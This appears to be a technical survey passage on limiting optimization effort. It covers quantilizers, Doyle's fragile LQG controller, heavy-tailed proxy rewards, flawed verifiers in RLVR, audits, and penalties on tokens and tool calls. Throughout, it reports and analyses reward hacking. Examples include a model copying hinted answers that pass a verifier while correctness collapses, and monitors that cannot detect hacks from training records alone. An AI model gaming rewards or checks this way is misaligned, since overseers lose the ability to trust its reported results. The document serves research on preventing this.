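The bound also helps with Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. MIRI points out that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the reference policy would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds one at most once in 10,000, even if that plan scores highest.

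Carey examined when this guarantee holds. Suppose the reference policy comes from human demonstrations whose true reward is, on average, k points lower than their proxy reward because of things the proxy omits. A quantilizer's true reward is then at least its proxy reward minus k/q. With k = 0.05, the possible loss is 0.5 points at q = 0.1 and 5 points at q = 0.01, so a smaller q is worthwhile only if it raises the proxy reward by more than it raises the possible loss.

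This version of the guarantee requires that the proxy never underestimates an action. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 100 points and the other half a hidden harm of 100. These cancel on average, so k is zero. But if the harmful actions score slightly higher on the proxy, the quantilizer chooses only those and loses 100 points every time. When hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, Carey proves that only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

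Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, by training networks to copy the highest-scoring demonstrations. In all three, agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it and got less true reward than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was video pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the quantilizer knows the reference policy exactly, but Carey's networks had only samples from it. The pinball data came from 380 games, so the best 1 percent was about four games.

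### Where the quantilizer's bound fails

The bound does not protect against harm that is common in the reference policy. If people take a certain shortcut in 1 percent of cases, and taking it raises the proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it every time. In Ziegler's summarization experiment, 10 percent of the original model's summaries already copied the article's first three words, so even a mild quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have copied them in every summary.

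Repeated use also weakens the bound when a harm requires several steps. If each decision carries its own separate risk, the total expected harm after 1,000 decisions is still at most 100 times what the reference policy would cause by facing the same decisions. But suppose a disaster requires three fairly ordinary actions in a row, each of which the reference policy takes 1 percent of the time. The reference policy causes the disaster once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes separately at each step, with q = 0.01, may cause it every time, because it can make each action 100 times more likely and therefore the whole sequence a million times more likely.

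Quantilizing once over complete plans restores the factor of 100, but the agent can't revise its plan as it learns more. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy, though it assumes that the costs are independent.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes another approach, in which the agent picks a state at random from those with high observed rewards and stays there. Suppose one of 100 states has a falsely high observed reward, and ten states have observed rewards of at least 0.9 out of 1. At least nine of those ten rewards are genuine, so an agent that picks one of the ten states at random gets a true reward of at least 0.81 on average, while a maximizer might choose the false one and get nothing. The guarantee can become much weaker if the agent can't collect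 reward by staying in one state, because it then spends much of its time moving between the good ones.

A quantilizer also needs a reference policy that people trust. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses using a language model prompted to write as a good and capable person would. The simplest method is to draw 100 responses and return the one with the highest score. A response must be drawn to be returned, and its chance of being drawn is at most 100 times its reference probability, so the bound still holds. But the model might write as someone who only believes they are good, or as a deceptive AI posing as a good person. A commenter on the post thought these flaws mattered more than the loss of safety from choosing a small q.

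The method also takes a lot of computing for what it achieves. Choosing the best of 100 responses takes about 100 times as much computing as writing one, and it narrows the choice by only log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. Each further halving of q adds one bit and doubles both the computing and the harm that the bound allows.

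## The case that limiting effort cannot make up for a bad signal

Penalties, bands and caps change how strongly a controller responds to its measurements, but they don't improve the measurements. People who would fix the signal first think that measurement quality decides whether a system is safe, and that no penalty on effort can make up for bad measurements. Their oldest evidence is John Doyle's 1978 example, which showed that the LQR's margins can vanish when the controller has to estimate the plant's state.

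### Doyle's example

Doyle's plant has two state variables, and the sensor measures only one of them:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

measurement = x₁ + v

Here u is the action, w is a random disturbance of strength σ, and v is sensor noise of strength 1. The plant is unstable, and the action affects x₁ only through x₂. The controller minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a smaller q gives effort more relative weight.

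Because the controller can't measure x₂, it uses a *Kalman filter*. This program simulates the plant, compares the simulated measurement with the real one, and corrects its estimates of x₁ and x₂ in proportion to the difference. If the noise is as the designer described it, no other method gives more accurate estimates. Engineers call an LQR that acts on a Kalman filter's estimates an *LQG* controller, where the G stands for Gaussian noise. It achieves the lowest average cost possible with this sensor.

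In Doyle's example the best action is −f times the sum of the two estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates with the same gain d, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now suppose that the actuator delivers m times the action the controller commands. The filter continues to simulate a plant with m = 1, so its estimates go wrong. The loop can be stable only if

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

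The condition on the right requires m to stay below 1 + 1/(df). Since q and σ are positive, f and d are both greater than 4, so df is greater than 16. The loop therefore fails if the actuator is 6.25 percent too strong, and usually fails at an error well below that. A heavier penalty on effort brings f closer to 4 but never below it.

With σ = 1, three effort weights give the following tolerances. The effort weight is 1/q, the penalty on effort relative to an error weight of 1.

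| Effort weight | Loss of strength tolerated, both states measured | Loss tolerated with the filter | Excess strength tolerated with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 84% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 53% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 7.8% | 5.9% |

When the controller measures both states, it tolerates any excess, however large. With the filter, raising the effort weight ten-thousandfold increases the tolerated excess by only four percentage points, and few real actuators are predictable to within 6 percent. Larger values of σ reduce the tolerance, which approaches zero as q and σ grow.

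*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) applies the example to reinforcement learning, using a version of the plant in which the controller acts at fixed intervals. The optimal controller for this version fails if the actuator is 0.07 percent too strong or 2 percent too weak. If a learning algorithm found this controller by trial and error, the result would be just as fragile. The training score would not show this, because the controller is optimal for the plant used in training.

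### Recovering the margins

Engineers did not give up on filters after 1978, because a designer can often get the margins back. Suppose the filter corrects its estimate of x₁ with gain k₁ and its estimate of x₂ with gain k₂. The upper limit on the actuator's strength then becomes

m < 1 + (1 + k₂ − k₁)/(f k₁).

In Doyle's example, the disturbance pushes both variables equally, which makes k₁ and k₂ equal, so their difference contributes nothing. But the designer doesn't have to give the filter a true description of the noise. If the designer pretends that the disturbance enters only where the actuator does, and that it is enormous, k₂ becomes much larger than k₁. With q = 1, the results on the same plant are:

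| Pretended strength of the disturbance | k₁ | k₂ | Actuator strengths tolerated, as a multiple of nominal | Timing error tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° |
| 10⁶ | 47 | 1,046 | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° |
| 10¹² | 1,416 | 1.0 million | 0.47 to 167 | 61° |
| No filter, both states measured | – | – | 0.47 and above | 62° |

Engineers call this *loop transfer recovery*. It works because a filter designed for huge disturbances relies much more on the sensor than on its own simulation, so a mistake in the simulation does less damage. But the filter is no longer the most accurate one, and it passes far more sensor noise to the actuator. In the third row, a sensor error of one unit makes the estimate of x₂ change at a rate of a million units per unit of time. Full recovery isn't possible on some plants, most often those that first move the wrong way when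 pushed.

An ordinary industrial controller, which reacts to the error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, also does well on Doyle's plant. With standard tuning, it tolerates any actuator strength above a third of nominal and a timing error of 46 degrees. It uses the same single sensor as the LQG controller, so Doyle's example shows that robustness can depend on how the controller turns a limited measurement into an estimate, not that the plant needs a better sensor. In such a case, the effort weight is the wrong thing to adjust.

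### Rewards with heavy tails

In AI training, the measurement is the proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split it into the true reward and an error, and asked when a KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting the error. The answer depends largely on how common very large errors are. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They proved that, with a heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true reward.

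Their construction picks a high threshold t and makes responses that score above it more common, until they appear with probability c/t for some constant c. It makes all other responses slightly rarer to compensate. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because the policy earns more than t with probability c/t. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(t)],

where P(t) is the probability of scoring above t under the reference policy. The logarithm grows as t rises, but if the tail is heavy it grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression falls to zero.

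As an example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, and let c be 10. When the policy does exceed the threshold, it exceeds it by half on average, so the gain is about 15 points:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance afterwards | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
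| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 15 | 0.0000004 |

If the chance is 1/t^0.8 instead, the gain grows without limit while the divergence still falls to zero. No value of β can prevent this, because the penalty is β times the divergence and so also falls to zero.

When errors have a lighter tail, the same trick takes many more nats. If the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, a gain of 10 points takes about 10 nats wherever the policy's designer sets the threshold. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain with a threshold of 1,000 takes about 5,000 nats.

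The policy in the table's middle row behaves like the reference policy 99,999 times in 100,000. Its users get responses of the same quality as before, and someone who checked a thousand of them would have a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The word "catastrophic" overstates the result, which is that the training achieved nothing, though a response with an enormous false score could also do harm.

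If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, the KL penalty works much better. As shown earlier, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β). When the reward is the sum of the true reward and the error, this factor splits into one part for each, so each increases separately. Suppose both follow bell curves under the reference policy, with a variance of 1 for the true reward and 4 for the error. At β = 0.5, the best policy raises the average true reward by 2 points and the average error by 8. Four fifths of the apparent improvement comes from the error, but the true reward still rises, and it continues to rise as β falls.

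Independence is a demanding assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. They give an example in which strong optimization fails even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. True quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one unit from the average, but for the rest it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. An agent that accepts only responses scoring above 10 will find almost only near-average responses with large positive errors, because an error of 10 is five standard deviations from the mean, while a true quality of 10 is ten standard deviations from the mean. However high the threshold, the average true quality of the accepted responses never gets far above 1.

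This agent resembles a satisficer with a very high threshold. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising such an agent's threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to where it started. The problem is therefore not limited to KL divergence.

### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They had each model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had the larger one also score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked close to a bell curve. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but random tokens are not much like a real reference policy's output.

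Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that would get very high scores from the larger model. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chat model's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this sequence in 1 percent of its responses would move 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise its average score by about 0.02 points. These reward models don't seem to allow the hack the theorem describes, which gains a lot of score for a small move from the chat model.

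The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and it measured the total score, which can look light-tailed even if the error isn't. The two models are also old and small. But the result fits the fact that training on human preferences has mostly worked. It doesn't explain why experiments on small reward models have found over-optimization anyway. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the true reward, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad ones. If so, the danger depends more on which responses are overrated than on how thick the tail is.

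Future rewards could be more dangerous. An agent rewarded for trading profits would have a heavy-tailed reward because financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a bug in a simulator can produce scores thousands of times higher than normal. A designer can rule out unlimited scores by capping the reward in both directions, but then a trading agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

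The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists. Training can reinforce only the responses an agent produces, so it would reach this policy only if the agent could work out where the extreme scores were, or if the distribution of errors had such a heavy tail that large errors appeared early in training.

Heavy tails are a reason to distrust the KL penalty, but they don't rule out other limits on effort. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't make any response more than 100 times as common, whereas the policy in the table's middle row makes extreme responses ten trillion times as common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a *Rényi divergence*. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of each response's probability ratio. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm,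 so a huge ratio counts heavily even if the response remains rare. For the middle row, the Rényi divergence is 18.4 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.0003. The paper proves that capping the Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward bounded for a large class of heavy-tailed rewards, though that class excludes power laws like the one in the table. The proof also doesn't show that the true reward improves.

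### A verifier that accepts wrong answers

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming with a *verifier*, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Capping the reward does not correct a verifier's errors, because the reward is already only 0 or 1. If the tests miss a case, the verifier accepts some wrong programs and gives them the same reward as right ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) asked whether anything recorded during such training, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), could reveal these errors. They assumed that the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

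The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, program A is correct and program B is a hack. In the other, B is correct and A is the hack. The verifier accepts both programs and gives each a reward of 1 in either world. If training starts from the same model and makes the same random choices, the training record is therefore identical in both worlds, including every response, reward, gradient and parameter, however long training runs.

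A monitor that uses only this record therefore can't detect whether hacks exist, because its alarm goes off equally often whether they do or not. Even with the information that some accepted answers are hacks, it can't identify which ones. And no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also making correct answers rarer, because any update that makes B less likely reduces hacks in one world and correct answers in the other.

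The KL penalty falls under this last result because it depends only on the current policy and the reference policy, which are the same in both worlds. Moya and colleagues show that the penalty limits how much the probability of a hack can change. If training starts at the reference policy, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts at the start. The probability of a hack can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence. With p at 69.5 percent and β = 10, that allows a change of about 12 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the formula allows more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The change could be an increase or a decrease. If a policy has already become more honest than its reference, a penalty that pulls it back will make hacks more common.

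Moya and colleagues illustrated this in a small simulated problem, using a different penalty that applied to how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters. Without the penalty, training made one group of accepted answers more common at the expense of another. A heavy penalty temporarily reversed this. The researchers could swap which group they labelled correct without changing anything in the training run, so whether the penalty had reduced hacking depended entirely on the labels.

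The theorems concern guarantees, so a penalty or monitor may still work well on a particular task. They also assume that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond what the verifier reports. A person who reads a program and sees that it only prints the expected test results knows more than that, and can rule out that the program is correct. A second model that understands the task can also provide extra knowledge. Such knowledge can help, but it has to come from somewhere other than the penalty.

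### Training with a few audits

To test how much a bad verifier matters in practice, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on an artificial task. Each prompt gave the model six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. A correct answer therefore had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a "hint", an answer that ended correctly but had mistakes earlier, so the model could satisfy the verifier by copying it.

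At the start, the verifier accepted 69.5 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 30.5 percent were correct. After 20 rounds of training, it accepted 99.4 percent, so the reward looked almost perfect, but only 2.2 percent of the answers were correct.

Hacks were more common than correct answers at the start, at 39.1 percent of answers against 30.5 percent, and such a lead can decide the outcome. In the simplest model that Moya and colleagues analyze, with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, whichever accepted answer is more common gains on the other. Their simulations with larger sets of answers were less clear-cut. Correctness rose throughout when hacks made up a tenth of accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up three tenths, and fell from the beginning when they made up half.

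They then repeated the language-model training with *audits*, which check whether an accepted answer is correct. After each batch, the method estimates which change to the model would make hacks more common, removes the part of that change that would also affect the overall acceptance rate, and moves the model in the opposite direction. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2 percent and cut hacks to 1.7 percent. Auditing a quarter of them, about 72 answers per run, still raised correctness to 95.2 percent. Without the step that protects the acceptance rate, early progress was slower but the final results were at least as good, so most of the benefit came from the audits.

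The run without audits used no KL penalty, so it doesn't show how well one would have worked, but a penalty would probably have been a poor substitute for audits. Raising the hack rate from 39.1 to 97.2 percent requires a KL divergence of at least 0.80 nats, while raising the rate of correct answers from 30.5 to 97.2 percent requires at least 1.04. A limit on divergence tight enough to prevent the bad result would also have prevented the good one, because the hack was closer to what the model already did.

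The experiment is a favorable case for audits. The labels were always right, the task had a single obvious hack, and every accepted answer had a chance of being audited. Checking a long proof or a large software change takes much more work than comparing 12 digits, and an auditor who misses the same errors as the verifier adds nothing. The method also can't correct for hacks that auditors never examine, unless they resemble ones the auditors have examined.

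### A hedge against a bad reward

Wang and colleagues make a similar case about learned reward models. They call a KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it restricts how far the policy can move but leaves it maximizing the same mistaken reward. They would correct the reward instead, and use the KL divergence only to estimate how large the reward's errors have become.

A formula in their paper shows why the divergence is useful for this, and when it stops being useful. Let h be the size of the reward's error on a response. For any positive number λ, the average of h under the current policy is at most

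(1/λ) × [KL divergence + ln(average of exp(λh) under the reference policy)].

Suppose that errors under the reference policy are exponentially distributed with an average of 0.5. With the best choice of λ, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.57 on the average error of a policy 1 nat away. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(λh) is infinite for every λ, and the formula gives no limit. Kwa and colleagues found the same division between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors.

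Wang and colleagues' method adds a bonus to responses that might be better than the reward model estimates, and makes the bonus larger as the policy moves away from its reference. They trained a small model against one reward model and judged it with a stronger one. At its best point, their method had improved the judge's score by 1.43 points, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a common training algorithm. None of the runs used an explicit KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that correcting the reward beats penalizing divergence. Two other attempts to improve the signal did worse than GRPO. Averaging several reward models gave a best improvement of 0.94, and a standard method that optimizes for the worst plausible reward gave 0.79. Even with Wang and colleagues' method, the reward model's score had risen by 2.53 when the judge's had risen by 1.43.

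*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. It trains a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses, then optimizes a policy against this model and against an ordinary one, with and without a KL penalty. The penalty made the policy much better with the ordinary reward model but worse with the pessimistic one. We would expect this if the penalty mainly compensates for a bad signal, because once the signal improves, the penalty mostly prevents good changes. But the experiment also supports penalizing effort, since most developers have to work with the reward model they have, and the penalty helped greatly with the ordinary one.

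### How close the parallel with Doyle is

Doyle's example and the verifier theorems both show that no general guarantee exists, though they don't show that every system fails. Adjusting the penalty on effort cannot restore the guarantee in either case, because Doyle's limit of 6.25 percent holds for every effort weight and the argument about two worlds holds for every β.

The causes of failure are different, though. Doyle's sensor is noisy but unbiased, and the LQG controller works as well as possible unless the actuator is stronger or weaker than in the designer's model of the plant. A flawed verifier is wrong in a consistent direction, and training makes its errors more common even if the designer's model of everything else is perfect. Heavy-tailed reward errors also differ from Doyle's noise because a policy can learn actions that produce them, whereas a controller can't influence its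 sensor's errors.

When Doyle's loop becomes unstable, anyone watching the sensor can see the measured variable oscillate or diverge, whereas in the verifier experiment the measurement kept improving as the model got worse. An engineer can also restore the margins on Doyle's plant by redesigning the filter around the same sensor, but under the verifier theorems no reprocessing of the same record can help.

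The closest match in control theory is a principle that Moya and colleagues cite from the security of power grids and other physical systems. If an attack produces exactly the same sensor readings as normal operation, no monitor that relies on those readings can detect it. Grid operators get around this by using physical models of the network to work out which combinations of events could do damage. In AI training, that kind of outside knowledge comes from audits, each of which checks a single answer.

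## What should count as effort

A designer who penalizes an agent for effort has to choose what to measure. An engineer with an electric motor can measure current or torque, and both have a known relation to heat, wear and the electricity bill. AI agents have no agreed equivalent. Researchers have tried counting words and tool calls, measuring how far training moves a policy, comparing the situations an agent ends up in, and estimating how much it changes the world. These measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. For example, an agent that reads forty web pages before answering a question makes far more tool calls than one that deletes a company's backups with a single command, but it changes the world far less.

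### Robots that jerk and robots that stand still

Simulated robots are the closest case to the engineers' own, because their actions are forces. Learning algorithms often produce robots that switch between a full push one way and a full push the other way, which engineers call *bang-bang control*. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trace this to rewards that put no price on action. Suppose that at some moment each unit of action is worth b to the robot, and that the action a has to lie between −1 and 1. The best action is the one that makes b × a, minus the charge, as large as possible:

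| Value of a unit of action, b | No charge | Charge of \|a\| | Charge of a² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the robot pushes as hard as it can for even the slightest advantage. A penalty on the absolute size of the action creates a dead band, so the robot does nothing until the advantage b exceeds 1 and then pushes as hard as it can. Only the squared penalty makes the robot push gently when the advantage is small.

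Seyde and colleagues took four learning algorithms and replaced the usual policy, which can choose any action in the range, with one that could choose only the two extremes. On most of the simulated robots they tried, the restricted policy did about as well. The unrestricted policies had mostly ended up at the extremes anyway.

A charge can cause the opposite failure when rewards are rare. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 points for the effort of each attempt. A skilled robot that reaches the goal gains 0.99 points. But a beginner that moves at random and reaches the goal once in 1,000 attempts loses 0.009 points per attempt on average, so it does better by standing still, and then it never finds the goal. This happened in Seyde and colleagues' experiments on versions of three tasks with rare rewards and a charge on action. The policies that could choose small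 or zero actions learned to avoid the charge and earned nothing. The policy restricted to the two extremes solved the tasks, because it incurred the full charge whatever it did and so had no reason to hold back.

The timing of effort penalties matters too. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trained a walking robot that received its main reward at the end of each attempt and penalties along the way, which were larger when it walked than when it waited. The algorithm also discounted the future. At a discount of 1 percent per step, a penalty 100 steps away counts for only 37 percent of its size, so putting off the walk makes its penalties count for less. The designers had to add another penalty for waiting while far from the target.

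Even for robots, the size of a command is a poor measure of effort. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) describes a robot with both wheels and propellers. Equal wheel and propeller commands use different amounts of electricity, so the designers penalized estimated electrical energy rather than command size. They still needed a separate penalty of 30 points for hitting something with a propeller, because a collision can wreck a robot without using much energy.

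*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared a penalty on power with the more common combination of penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. As the weight on power rose from 0 to 1, consumption fell from 17.7 to 13.7 watts, while the error in the robot's walking speed rose from 7.9 to 9.2 percent. The combined penalties produced a less efficient robot than most settings of the power penalty, and the designers had to tune three weights in different units. The power penalty worked better here because the designers knew what they wanted to save and could express it in watts.

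### Counting tokens

A token is a language model's nearest equivalent to a watt. Tokens cost money and take time to generate, and models that reason at length before answering often write far more of them than they need. A common remedy, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), is to reward a correct answer with 1 minus a small penalty for each token and give no reward for a wrong answer.

Applying the same length penalty to easy and hard questions can discourage useful work on the hard ones. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, minus 0.02 per thousand tokens, and a wrong answer earns 0. On an easy question, writing 10,000 tokens instead of 2,000 raises the chance of a correct answer from 98 to 99 percent. The average reward falls from 0.94 to 0.79, so training favors the short answer, and most users would agree. On a hard question, the extra tokens raise the chance from 30 to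 35 percent, but the average reward still falls, from 0.288 to 0.280. Training again favors the short answer, which is now five percentage points less likely to be correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* calls this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty, and gives it as one of two reasons why adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes models worse.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) cites evidence that models write too much on easy questions and give up too early on hard ones. Applying the same length penalty to every question helps with the first problem but worsens the second. During training, the paper's method has the model answer each question several times and adjusts length only if the longer and shorter answers differ clearly in accuracy.

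Some researchers penalize particular words instead of all of them. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in the reasoning of two models on competition mathematics, and found that accuracy fell as these words became more frequent. The words may not cause the errors, because a model probably uses them more on problems it is going to get wrong. An experiment in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) is better evidence, because it penalized such words and measured the result. Across five benchmarks, a small model's average accuracy rose from 48.5 to 50.7 percent while its reasoning shrank from 11,200 to 10,100 tokens. In a version of the model compressed to three bits per parameter, accuracy rose from 37.8 to 39.7 percent and length fell from 15,000 to 11,800 tokens. Penalizing random tokens made little difference,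 and penalizing the other lists of tokens the researchers tried lowered accuracy, so the choice of which tokens to penalize matters a good deal.

A short answer does not necessarily show restraint, either. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to label posts and rewarded only for correct labels. Nothing penalized length, yet their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and became nearly empty. The researchers treat this as reward hacking, although effort measured in tokens had fallen.

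### Counting tool calls

Tool calls look like a better unit for agents, because an agent acts on the world through its tools. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools. In 83 percent of the attempts, a judge model found calls that the agent could have dropped or merged without losing the evidence for its answer. The rate was similar for the larger and the smaller model.

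The most common kind of waste, aimless searching and rechecking, did the least harm. Repeating an earlier call and failing to follow up a clue were more often associated with wrong answers. A simple count can't distinguish a repeated call from a useful one, and failing to follow up a clue doesn't add a call at all. A count of calls therefore measures resource use fairly well but misses much of what goes wrong.

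A model can also easily avoid a penalty on tool calls by making none. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, it drifted towards answering without tools partway through training. Such a drift is hard to reverse because the learning algorithm scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Once every attempt makes zero calls, there are no attempts with calls to compare against, so the algorithm can't measure whether calls help.

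Their alternative sets a budget for each task before training starts, and measures cost as

(calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of the required evidence not found.

With a budget of four calls, an agent that makes four different calls and finds all the evidence gets a penalty of 1. An agent that guesses the right answer without making any calls also gets a penalty of 1, because it found none of the evidence. An agent that makes four calls, including two repeats, and finds half the evidence gets a penalty of 2. The reward multiplies the resulting efficiency score by success, with limits chosen so that a failed attempt can never outscore a successful one, which a simple deduction per call can't guarantee.

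On GAIA, five of the method's six combinations of model size and effort setting beat the original model on both success and number of calls, and the sixth matched its success with 59 percent fewer calls. None of the three models stopped using tools. On four other sets of questions, the middle-sized model made fewer calls but lost accuracy at both effort settings. The method also depends on a judge model that reads a successful attempt at each task and lists the evidence it needed. A designer who has that knowledge of the task could put it directly into the reward.

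Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that uniform charges discourage tool use exactly where a model needs it. They force at least two of every 16 attempts at a question to do without tools, and make the charge depend on difficulty d, the share of attempts that fail. The multiplier on an attempt's reward is

d + (1 − d) × exp(−β × extra calls),

where extra calls are those beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed. (This β sets the strength of the tool charge and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) With β at 0.5, two extra calls reduce the reward by 57 percent on a question that the model nearly always gets right (d = 0.1), but by only 6 percent on one that it nearly always gets wrong (d = 0.9).

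On four sets of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 51.6 with 2.08 tool calls per question, compared with 46.8 and 2.87 calls for ordinary training. On mathematics, its accuracy rose from 60.2 to 63.5 percent, but it made slightly more calls, 0.99 against 0.96. Chen and colleagues also changed how training weights individual tokens, so the new penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The measure of difficulty also relies on the verifier. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer that the model can produce without tools, the method treats the question as easy and penalizes calls that might have found the right answer.

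*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) applies a dead band to the number of calls an agent makes. If a task needs four calls, the penalty starts only at the seventh. This removes the pressure to skip a useful check, but it requires knowing how many calls the task needs.

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that an earlier penalty on tool calls cut redundant calls without reducing correctness. All these results concern waste, and none shows that an agent that makes fewer calls is less likely to do damage.

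### How far a policy moves, and which way

The KL penalty measures effort as distance from a reference policy, so it applies to any kind of behavior without a list of tools or words. But a policy that has learned to write better summaries can be just as far from the reference as one that has learned to fool the reward model.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at direction instead. In each training step the model writes several responses to a prompt. Those that score above the group's average have a positive advantage and become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If the reward model gets the sign of an advantage wrong, training pushes that response the wrong way. So the researchers ask how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. The answer is

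Δ = |advantage| / distance of the response from the group's average,

where the distance is between the reward model's internal representations. Each response then gets a weight of 1 − ε/Δ in the update, where ε is the size of error that the designer wants to guard against.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.2, but the first lies 0.5 from the average and the second lies 4 from it. Their values of Δ are 0.4 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the first gets a weight of 0.75. The second gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. A response far from the average needs a much larger advantage to get a positive weight.

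To test this, Ono and colleagues used a stronger reward model as the judge of true quality. With ordinary training, the weaker model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50 percent, or chance, as the KL divergence grew. With the new weights, it stayed near 60 percent and was higher than with ordinary training at every KL divergence they measured. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the new weights beat human-written summaries 60 percent of the time, against 21 percent with ordinary training and the same KL penalty. A different model, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed no gain on that task (66.0 against 66.9 percent), and a competing method reached 78.3 percent.

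How far a model moves still matters, as well as the direction it moves in. When Ono and colleagues cut the KL coefficient to a tenth of its usual value, the true reward collapsed under both methods.

Limiting how far the new policy can move from the old one also ties it to the old one's faults. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough that every probability can be computed exactly. A two-layer network learns 64 single-digit multiplications, and for each one the verifier accepts the correct product and one particular wrong answer. At the start, about 13 percent of the accepted answers are wrong.

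When each multiplication had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty nearly eliminated these errors, and accuracy reached 0.978. Because one set of parameters handles all 64 problems, learning to avoid a wrong answer on the 63 problems where the verifier rejects it also makes it rarer on the one where the verifier accepts it. Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy to 0.821. As shown earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the original odds between any two responses with equal rewards. If 13 percent of the accepted answers are wrong at the start, 13 percent stay wrong, and accuracy can't get above about 87 percent even if the verifier accepts every answer.

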